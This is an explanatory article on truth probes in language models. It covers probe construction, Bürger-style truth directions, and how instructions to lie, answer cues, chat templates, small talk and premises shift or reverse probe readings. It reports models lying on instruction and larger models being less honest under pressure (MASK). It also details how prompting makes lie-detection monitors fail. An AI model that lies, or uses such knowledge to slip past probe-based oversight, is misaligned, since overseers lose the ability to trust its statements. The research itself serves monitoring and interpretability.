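# How lie instructions, false examples and personas change what truth probes read inside language models

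## How researchers read truth from a model's activations

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the statement. Researchers have built such probes since 2022, and the better ones make few mistakes on plain factual sentences. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because models sometimes produce falsehoods even when their activations contain enough information to identify them as false. A reliable probe would detect these falsehoods without relying on what the model writes. But a probe's score depends on the prompt as well as the statement. If the prompt tells the model to lie, shows it wrong answers or gives it a character to play, a probe that did well on plain sentences can lose some or all of its accuracy, or score false statements above true ones.

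### One sentence inside a model

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that several of these studies use, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Its values at a given layer and position are the activations.

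Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions, so that a head working at "France" can bring in what earlier layers computed at "Paris". A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the attention step as

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ Attₕ(Pₕ xₗ)

where xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, Pₕ maps it into the smaller space of head h, Attₕ mixes in other positions, and Qₕ maps the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

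In these models, attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones. In "Paris is in France.", the vector at "Paris" therefore cannot reflect which country the sentence names, but the vector at "France" or the full stop can reflect the whole claim. For this reason, researchers usually read activations at the end of the statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, preferred the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that true and false statements ending in "China" fell into one cluster. Other researchers read activations at the last token before an answer, or at the answer itself. A probe fitted at one position may not work at another.

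### Building a probe and scoring it

Researchers collect statements labeled true or false, run each through the model, save the activation vector at one layer and one token position, and train a classifier on the saved vectors. The model's weights don't change. If the classifier is linear, it learns a single direction in activation space, the truth direction, along which true and false statements separate.

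The simplest way to get one is to average the vectors of the true statements (μ⁺), average those of the false ones (μ⁻), and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new vector x, measured from the average of the data, then gets the score θ · x, which grows as x lies further towards the "true" end. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1. The other common choice is the logistic probe, which learns its direction w by optimisation. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the formula is

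p(true) = σ(w · (x − μ))

with μ the mean of all the training activations. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can.

The directions found by logistic regression and by the difference of means can differ, for example when an unrelated feature also varies in the data along a line that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its direction, w, to cancel the interference from that feature. This helps it classify the examples but moves w away from the truth direction, while the difference of means does not tilt. Marks and Tegmark found the two about equally accurate in larger models, but when they shifted activations along each direction, the difference-of-means direction had the stronger effect on the model's output in seven of eight conditions.

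Accuracy is the share of statements that land on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. It falls when all the scores shift up or down together. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested a classifier on sentences that the model OPT-6.7b had generated. It labeled about 70% of them true, and raising the threshold to roughly 0.88 increased accuracy at one layer from 64% to 71%. AUROC avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements but scores the false ones higher. Poulis and colleagues found AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they trained probes on sentences like the Paris one and tested them on versions with "not".

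Cosine similarity compares two directions instead of two sets of scores:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular directions to −1 for opposite ones. A low value can be misleading because noise can hide a real alignment. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, leaving all the others to contribute noise. Plain cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while a version that weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it accounted for 98%.

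### Logit lens, patching and steering

A model ends its computation by normalising the final vector and multiplying it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. For the prompt "The city of Paris is in", it would show the layer at which "France" first gets the highest score. Raw middle-layer readings can be poorly calibrated, so the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that such readings have exposed facts that a model was explicitly told not to reveal. However, a lens only shows what already resembles a next-token prediction, and the activations could represent truth in some other form.

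Activation patching changes a model's activations to test how they affect its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the second, replace one activation with its saved value, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this across layers and components. Copying an activation from a prompt where the model behaves correctly into one where it doesn't tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. An activation can be sufficient but not necessary if another component can produce the same behaviour. A positive result concerns only the difference between the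 two prompts. Patching between an honest prompt and a lying prompt that are otherwise identical will show where the instruction matters, but may miss the components that recall the fact in both.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Li and colleagues choose the attention heads whose outputs best predict truth and shift each head's output by αsθ, where θ is the head's truth direction, s is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. They apply the shift at every token the model generates. If the answers become more truthful, the direction has some causal influence on output, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish. Setting α too high makes the answers less helpful.

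### Truth, honesty and whose statement it is

Marks and Tegmark distinguish the truth of a statement from compliance, which is whether it does what the prompt asked. If a prompt asks for a wrong answer about which country Paris is in, the continuation "Paris is in Egypt" is false but compliant. They deliberately left this case out of their study.

Poulis and colleagues separate work on directions that track the truth of statements in a model's input from work on directions that track the truth of its answers. For a statement, the true-or-false label applies to text already in the input, while for a question it applies to the model's answer. Just before the answer begins, the activations could represent the correct answer, the answer the model is about to give, or both. These answers are usually the same, but they differ when the model follows an instruction to lie.

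Truthfulness, which means saying what is true, also differs from honesty, which means saying what one believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately in models. It defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently across related questions when nothing pressures it to deceive. The belief is accurate if it matches the facts, and a lie is a statement that differs from the belief, made so that someone will accept it. A model can therefore be honest but wrong. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

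Researchers train probes on statements labeled true or false. When the statements are as easy as the location of Paris, the model's beliefs match the facts, so the labels can't show whether the probe has learned to detect what is true or what the model believes. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple statements also don't settle whether a probe has learned "commonly believed" instead.

### How truth directions were found

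The first search used no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote out each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". They subtracted each group's average activation so that the probe could not simply detect the answer word. Their method, contrast-consistent search, then looked for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to one, without giving both a probability of one half. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. They also tried starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered output accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe stayed accurate despite the misleading prompt, as hoped, but this result comes from one model. Most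 of the others they tried kept answering as before, so there was no lost accuracy for the probe to recover.

Azaria and Mitchell returned to using labels. They trained a small non-linear network on a model's activations for 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, always testing it on a topic it had not seen. Accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7B at the best-performing layers, 20 and 16 of 32 respectively. The paper's title, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", overstates what they tested. Most of the sentences came from outside the model, and the 245 that OPT generated were ordinary continuations, true or mistaken, with no instruction to deceive. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that these probes failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that the probes had learned something merely correlated with truth.

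Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to every attention head of LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Probe accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own generated answers, but the probe had an easier task, since it only had to classify finished answers and would get half of them right by guessing. Steering provides stronger evidence, as it raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

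Marks and Tegmark kept their statements as plain as possible and used patching to find which activations to probe. They gave the model a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far the output moved from FALSE to TRUE. The activations that mattered were over the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token of the prompt, where the prediction could already be read. They put their probes at the end of the statement. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers scored above 95% on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Adding a direction learned from city statements to false vocabulary statements moved LLaMA-2-13B 85% of the way to treating them as true, and subtracting it from true ones moved the model 97% of the way to treating them as false.

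Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes weren't just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Likely text tends to be false in negated sentences like this one, and probes trained on likely versus unlikely text did worse than chance on them. But the difference-of-means direction from such text steered the 13B model quite well, which they could not explain.

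Researchers are less sure why models encode truth at all. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict the next words better if it registers whether the text it is reading is true or false. They reproduced this effect in a one-layer toy model and found a corresponding pattern in pretrained models. On this account, the truth signal helps the model predict text, which doesn't require the signal to stay the same when the context changes.

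Not every model has a consistent truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The structure comes from training, since AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.58 in an 8B model with random weights, compared with 1.0 in the trained one. The link with capability is plausible but rough, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also read the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, not far above the layers where Poulis and colleagues found the sign reversed on negated sentences, so some of the 8B failures may be due more to the choice of layer than to the model.

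A probe trained on plain statements will score "The city of Paris is in France" as true when it reads a well-chosen layer of a capable model. If an instruction to lie comes before the sentence, the score at the same layer and position changes, sometimes a great deal. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths failed almost entirely when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The sentence is still true and the probe's weights are the same, so the activations must have changed. The changed score alone is consistent with three explanations: the model may no longer represent the statement as true, it may still do so but with something about the coming answer mixed into the reading, or it may now represent truth along a direction that the old probe doesn't measure.

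## Three accounts of what a misleading prompt changes

When an instruction to judge statements incorrectly makes a probe score "The city of Paris is in France" as false, the changed-belief explanation is that the instruction has changed what the model itself represents as true. If so, other conclusions the model draws from the same fact should change too, such as which currency a visitor to Paris needs, even when the instruction to lie doesn't cover that question.

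On the answer-variable account, the model still represents the sentence as true. It also represents the answer it is about to give, "False", along a second direction, and the probe's score mixes the two. The probe had this fault from the start, because it was trained on honest prompts, where the sentence's truth and the model's answer never differed.

According to the rotation account, the model still encodes truth under the new prompt, but along a different direction, and its later layers read truth from that direction. This account does not involve a second variable.

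There is also a trivial possibility, which is that the prompt adds the same vector to every activation, whether the statement is true or false. Say a probe gives true statements a score of 1 and false ones −1, with the threshold at 0, and the instruction lowers every score by 3. The scores become −2 and −4, so the probe labels everything false and its accuracy drops to 50%. The true statements still score higher than the false ones, so AUROC within the lying prompt is still 1, and subtracting the average activation under that prompt repairs the threshold. (Pooling both prompts before computing AUROC would hide this, since it gives 0.75 here.)

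Something like this shift occurs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the model's average activation for obedient lies from its average for honest answers. Along the resulting direction, trials where the model disobeyed the instruction to lie still grouped with the obedient lies, so the direction seems to reflect the instruction rather than the answer. But a constant shift cannot make false statements score higher than true ones under the same prompt, so a real reversal has to be explained by one of the other accounts.

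### A model built for the word "not"

Negation produces a similar reversal with no instruction involved, and it comes with a worked-out model. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), set out to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They describe an activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity, +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true from false, but its sign depends on the polarity.

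Affirmative statements (p = +1) separate along t_G + t_P, while negated ones (p = −1) separate along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum. If t_P is longer than t_G, that probe will rank negated statements backwards, even though t_G is the same for both kinds of statement. Training on both kinds and classifying along t_G fixes this. Bürger and colleagues report that a linear classifier was 93.8% accurate in 52 scenarios where a model itself produced the lies, so whatever the classifier measured was still detectable under at least some prompts that lead to lying.

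In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) computed separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found a cosine similarity of −0.415 between them. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which is the sum of the two, scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The main direction in the true-minus-false differences, found without polarity labels, closely matched the polarity-dependent direction (0.959) but not the general one (0.157). So the part of the signal that reverses under negation can be larger than the general part, even when the general direction still separates true statements from false ones.

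The balance between the two directions also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage. The safest reading of the equation is that it describes one layer at a time.

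### Putting the instruction in place of polarity

The same equation can describe an instruction to lie. What follows is algebra, and its numbers are made up for illustration; no experiment measured them. Write the activation at one layer and token position as

x = m + τs + τcr

where m is the mean, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and c is +1 when the prompt asks for honesty and −1 when it asks for lies. A constant shift would add one more term, c times a fixed vector, which moves the averages but not the directions.

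The vector s is the invariant component of the truth signal. It separates true statements from false ones and keeps its sign under either instruction. The vector r is the instruction-signed component, which reverses when the instruction changes. In a true-or-false task, r separates the two answers the model might give, because the product τc is +1 for a true statement judged honestly and for a false statement judged dishonestly, and an obedient model answers "True" in both cases.

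With c = +1, true and false statements separate along the honest direction, h = s + r. With c = −1, they separate along the lying direction, l = s − r. If s and r are perpendicular, so that s · r = 0, then

h · l = |s|² − |r|²

|h|² = |l|² = |s|² + |r|²

and dividing the first line by the second gives the cosine similarity. With k = |r|/|s|, the length of the instruction-signed component relative to the invariant one,

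cos(h, l) = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

In the table, |s| = 1 throughout, so only r changes. The scores are for a true statement under a probe that learned the honest direction h.

| k | Cosine of honest and lying directions | Score under honesty | Score under lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 10 | −8 |

Take k = 2. Under honesty the true statement sits at s + r from the mean, and its score is (s + r) · (s + r) = 1 + 4 = 5. Under lying it sits at s − r, and the score is (s + r) · (s − r) = 1 − 4 = −3. A false statement gets −5 and then +3. The probe has reversed completely, although s has not moved at all. (Vicidomini's −0.415 for negation would correspond to a k of about 1.6, if the two components there are perpendicular.)

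A probe that measured only along s would give the true statement a score of 1 under both prompts. Training on honest and lying prompts together can find this probe. With equal numbers of each, the r terms cancel, and the average true activation minus the average false one is exactly 2s. If three quarters of the examples are honest, the difference of means instead points along s + 0.5r, and with |r| = 2 this probe gives a true statement a score of −1 under the lying prompt. Someone who trained on such an unbalanced mix could see the reversal persist and wrongly conclude that no direction was invariant across the two prompts.

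The invariant probe also uses less of the signal, so it loses some accuracy on honest prompts, but it still works on dishonest ones. With random noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction and k still at 2, the honest-trained probe has an AUROC above 0.99 under honesty and about 0.03 under lying, while the probe along s has 0.92 under both.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Early layers | Late layers | Honest-trained probe under lying | Probe trained on both prompts |
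|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Normal until the instruction takes hold | Same line, but with true and false swapped or merged | AUROC near 0 if beliefs reverse, near 0.5 if they vanish | Cannot recover the facts under both prompts |
| Answer variable | Mostly s, so the two directions are parallel | r joins s and may outgrow it | Weakens as r grows, reverses once r is longer than s | Works, by finding s |
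| Rotation | Parallel until the turn begins | The lying direction has turned away | Weakens with the angle, reverses past 90 degrees | Works, unless the turn reaches 180 degrees |
| Constant shift | Same direction, different average | Same direction, different average | AUROC unchanged, accuracy may fall | Works, perhaps with a threshold for each prompt |

The changed-belief row describes a case where the prompt changes the model's belief about every statement. If it changed only some of those beliefs, the averages for true and false statements would move closer together along the original line, and the honest-trained probe would do worse without fully reversing.

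Yang and colleagues report that the honest and lying directions are nearly parallel in early layers and nearly opposite in late ones, so a constant shift can't be the whole explanation. This result doesn't favor the answer-variable account or the rotation account over the other, because their rows in the table contain the same prediction in different words.

A jointly trained probe is a better test for a wholesale change of belief. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements made under a "pretend to be dishonest" prompt did worse than chance on ordinary truths, with an AUROC of about 0.28, but a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on each of them. They argue that poor transfer between two datasets is not evidence that a shared direction is missing, because a probe trained on one dataset may fail to find it. The algebra supports this, since transfer is terrible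 at k = 2 even though s is still present.

But finding s does not show that the model still believes the fact. A truth signal that an early layer wrote stays in the residual stream unless something later cancels it, so a probe could detect the signal at a layer where nothing uses it any more.

### Why geometry alone cannot decide

The k = 2 row can also be described as a rotation, without using s or r. The truth direction has a length of √5, about 2.24, and the instruction turns it through about 127 degrees. This gives the same four average activations (for true and false statements under honest and lying prompts) as the two-component description.

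Nor is this special to the example. For any honest direction h and lying direction l, setting

s = (h + l) / 2 and r = (h − l) / 2

gives back h = s + r and l = s − r. The equation can never fail to fit, because there are four averages and, once the constant shift is included, four vectors to fit them with. Perpendicularity isn't a real restriction either. The two components come out perpendicular whenever h and l have equal length, and anyone who cares only about their directions can rescale them first. A plot of the lying direction swinging away from the honest one, layer by layer, is therefore equally a plot of r growing relative to s.

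The exception is when the two directions are exactly opposite. Then any probe that scores true above false under one prompt must score true below false under the other, so there is no invariant component. At any other angle there is one, though it may be small. Its length as a fraction of the honest direction's length is √((1 + cos)/2), which is 0.45 at a cosine of −0.6, 0.32 at −0.8 and 0.1 at −0.98. Noise in real activations could easily hide a component as small as the last, so a jointly trained probe can fail even when the directions are not exactly opposite.

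Training a new probe only under the lying prompt doesn't help much to tell the accounts apart. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes under honest, neutral and deceptive prompts to predict the "True" or "False" that each prompt called for. Because the probes worked under all three, Long and colleagues infer that the model still represents the facts and that later layers change the output, though they acknowledge that probes cannot prove this. The inference looks weaker than they suggest, because the answer a deceptive prompt requests is the opposite of the correct one, so a probe that predicts either also predicts the other. Probes would be just as accurate on a model whose beliefs had cleanly reversed.

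### Causal evidence that could separate them

The answer-variable account goes beyond the geometry by claiming that the model uses s and r as separate variables for different purposes, so changing one need not disturb the other. The rotation account implies a single truth signal, which the model either has or loses as a whole. An experimenter can test between the two accounts by removing each component in turn.

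The answer-variable and rotation accounts predict different results from removing r or s. In the earlier example, the true statement under the lying prompt sits at s − r from the mean, with k = 2. On the answer-variable account, removing r should undo the lie, or at least leave the answer undecided, while the model still uses the fact correctly wherever the instruction doesn't apply. Removing s should leave the lie in place but impair other uses of the fact. On the rotation account, both edits act on the same signal, so each should weaken the lie and the other uses of the fact together. Removing r should have about four times the effect of removing s, because r supplies four fifths of the signal along the lying direction and s supplies one fifth. These predictions assume a layer where the model has already computed its answer, since removing s before the model has computed r from it would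 disturb both the lie and the other uses of the fact on either account.

If the prompt had changed the model's belief, the model would already get the other uses of the fact wrong before any edit. Checking this requires separate belief tests.

Yang and colleagues patched average outputs of individual attention heads from lying runs into honest runs. A handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the answer. Patching in more of the top-ranked heads changed the answer more and rotated the truth direction further, while patching in randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. This identifies heads that matter, but because the answer and the truth direction changed together, Yang and colleagues claim only that the two changes have a common cause. Separating the accounts would require finding a head, or a set of heads, that changes one without the other.

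Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, come closer to removing components one at a time. They fitted the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under a deceptive prompt, then broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of many small features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on each. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%, even though the probe-only features changed the probe's score the most.

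So a large part of what a truth probe measures may have little to do with what the model says next. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way, and the model became no more accurate. This is roughly what we would expect if the removed features carry the answer, as r does, because removing them takes away support for the word "True" whether or not the statement is true. But Tiwari and colleagues tracked only the true-or-false answer and the probe's score, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the model could still use the facts in other ways.

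A probe might also be able to read the invariant component even if the model doesn't use it. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary factual questions, directions specific to one kind of truth slightly improved its preference for correct answers, while the direction shared across all kinds slightly worsened it. They had not told the model to lie, but if s is a similar shared direction, it could be useful for monitoring even if it plays no part in the model's answers.

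*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports a more drastic intervention. Researchers told a model to lie and set the outputs of its MLPs in layers 1 to 15 to zero at the "dummy" tokens, which the chat format places between the question and the answer. Averaged over 200 prompts, the model largely lost its ability to lie and began to tell the truth, while the same edit made little difference when the model was told to be honest. The model evidently still had access to the facts. But this result fits the changed-belief account as well as the answer-variable one, because if the instruction altered the belief in those layers, zeroing the MLP outputs would have prevented the change. Distinguishing the two accounts would require leaving those layers intact, letting the model settle on its lie, and then testing what it does with the fact elsewhere.

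## How harmless wording and added context move the truth direction

To interpret the angle between an honest direction and a lying one, we need to know how far the truth direction moves when the model isn't asked for anything false. Poulis and colleagues tested a very mild change in wording. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", or the same statement with "Is the following correct?" on the line before it and "Answer:" after it. They trained separate probes for the two conditions at every layer, always on the last token. Six of their nine tasks concerned cities, ranging from single facts to counting how many cities on a list are in a given country. The other three were arithmetic problems with one, two or three operations.

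### Asking whether the statement is correct

In early and middle layers, the directions learned from bare statements and from statements with a question had low cosine similarity across the tasks, and for the simplest factual ones they were almost perpendicular. For sums and counting, they became more alike in the last layers. Poulis and colleagues also tried other questions, such as whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE" and whether the model was able to evaluate its truthfulness. The directions learned under any two of these questions were very similar, so rephrasing the question changed the direction little.

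Adding the question affected existing probes less uniformly than one would expect from the cosine similarities. Probes trained on bare sums lost some accuracy but did not collapse, even though the directions had low similarity. Ying and colleagues' warning that plain cosine similarity underrates shared structure may apply here. For counting, performance fell a long way at every layer. For single facts and negated facts, it fell sharply at particular layers, so researchers reading different layers could disagree about whether the probe is robust.

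The layer also affects what a probe reads. Probes separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward for single facts stated alone, but truth became readable much later for sums and for counting over longer lists. On the simpler factual tasks, the truth direction also varied between early layers but was similar across late ones, with a sharp transition in between. At layer 7, where the polarity-dependent direction still outweighs the general one, a change in wording may disturb a signal that largely tracks the word "not", whereas at layer 25 it affects something closer to truth in general.

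Putting a question before the statement also improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks when the model read bare statements, and 1.0 when a question came first. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly without a question and reached 0.96 with one. The gain varied by model family, and in the Gemma models it appeared mainly in transfer from counting tasks to simple facts. Harder tasks remained difficult under every wording. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists.

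### The answer cue

Control prompts that Poulis and colleagues ran suggest that much of the change comes from the word "Answer" rather than from asking the model about correctness. When they removed "Answer" and left only "Is the following correct?" followed by the sentence, the direction was again closely aligned with that of the bare statement. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference, so the punctuation isn't responsible.

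Two more controls kept "Answer:" but replaced the question, one with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright." and the other with "Read the following sentence." In most layers, both produced directions with low similarity to the bare statement's direction, though a real question lowered the similarity further. Neither control improved the transfer from sums to facts. An answer cue after almost any opening seems to move the direction, and a question about truth seems to move it further and make it more consistent across tasks.

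The answer-variable account may explain this. At the full stop after "France", the model has just read a claim. At "Answer:", it is about to produce a word such as "Yes" or "True", and a probe trained there can use that word as well as the truth of the claim. This is an inference, since Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' outputs. If it is right, some of the apparent rotation under a harmless question occurs because the probe mixes the claim's truth with the coming answer, which is also why an honest-trained probe fails under a lie instruction.

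Formatting can also affect how well a probe works. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe trained on plain text and used inside a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. The probe still usually ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. But in layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, it did no better than chance.

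Directions for other concepts have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, then computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the 36 pairs. Directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Truth probes should be less exposed to this, because true and false statements come in the same wording and most of the wording's effect cancels in the subtraction. Noël's two sets of prompts differ in their wording, so its effect remains. Still, a direction can evidently be almost perfectly repeatable under one prompt and transfer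 poorly to another, and collecting more statements under the first prompt won't reveal the poor transfer.

### Small talk after a falsehood

The readout position also explains a failure in conversations. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) started with 5,202 true or false statements and built three kinds of short conversation that ended with the assistant stating one of them. They then made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the statement. They wrote all the conversations in advance, so the assistant's "lies" are scripted false statements. Before training the probe, they centred the activations for each format and topic, which removes any constant shift, and they always tested on a topic that the probe had not been trained on.

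In both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements transferred well to the short conversations and very poorly to the long ones. Training on a short conversation instead did not fix this. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens read the last token of the whole conversation, where the model may not need to carry forward information about whether the earlier claim is true. The failure does not mean that small talk erases this information at the claim itself. Attention covers only earlier tokens, so a probe reading there would return the same score with or without the small talk.

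When every conversation ended with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider truth and lies in what it had read, transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly in every format. A phrase asking it to count the letters also improved transfer, but by less. Part of the gain therefore comes from ending all the prompts identically, and the rest from directing the model back to the question of truth. The phrase about truth slightly reduced transfer among the short conversations. These results don't explain what happens in long role-play conversations, where the role comes before the statement and can change the statement's activations directly.

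### Sentences that bear on the statement

Text placed before a statement can change how the model represents it, and sometimes this change is appropriate. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put premises before hypotheses. One of their science questions asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The hypothesis is that a given answer, "December" or "June", is correct. The prompt calls the premises either correct or incorrect, and the probe reads the model's representation at the full stop that ends the hypothesis.

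They distinguish three things such a probe could be measuring. A prior belief, P(H), ignores the premise. A conditional belief, P(H | Q), takes the prompt's word for the premise. A marginal belief uses the model's own opinion of whether the premise is true and sums over the possibilities:

P(H, Q true) + P(H, Q false)

By the rules of probability, this sum equals P(H), so a perfectly consistent reasoner's marginal belief would equal its prior. A less consistent reasoner's belief might still shift if reading the premise made it consider something it had missed. But it should shift by the same amount whether the prompt labels the premise correct or incorrect.

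The table gives the average probability that a hypothesis is true, according to logistic probes on Llama-2-7B and to the model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect". The picture task uses captions of images that the model cannot see.

| Readout | Supporting premise, called correct | Supporting premise, called incorrect | No premise | Contradicting premise, called incorrect | Contradicting premise, called correct |
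|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, probe trained without premises (layer 16) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Science, probe trained with premises (layer 18) | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Science, model's own choice | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pictures, probe trained with premises (layer 16) | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Even a truth direction learned from hypotheses alone responds strongly to premises, and Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe beat chance and was unaffected by the premises. If the model stores a prior belief that doesn't depend on the context, these probes don't isolate it.

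The scores also fail to match the other two kinds of belief. If the model accepted what the prompt says, a supporting premise that the prompt calls incorrect should leave the hypothesis no more likely than it was alone, yet the average is about 0.60. If the model relied on its own beliefs, the first two columns should be equal, and they aren't. The picture task gives a stranger result, because the model has no belief of its own about the picture to set against the prompt. When the prompt denies that "Four children are playing in some water" describes a picture, a hypothesis such as "The children are wet" should lose support, but the probe gave hypotheses of this kind an average of 0.77. Merely mentioning the supporting content seems to account for much of the effect.

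Irrelevant text moved the scores as well. Schouten and colleagues replaced the words of each premise with random letters and compared the size of the resulting change with that of the real premise:

|p(h; random letters) − p(h)| / |p(h; real premise) − p(h)|

For the layer-16 science probe trained without premises, the average ratio was 1.04, so gibberish moved the score about as far as relevant information did. An unrelated but readable premise gave 0.90. Training with premises lowered the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58 at layer 18, which is still a lot of movement for text with no bearing on the hypothesis. Llama-2-13B was not consistently better. The ratios use absolute changes, so random movements up and down don't cancel, and a probe can have a high ratio while still classifying most hypotheses correctly when a relevant premise is present.

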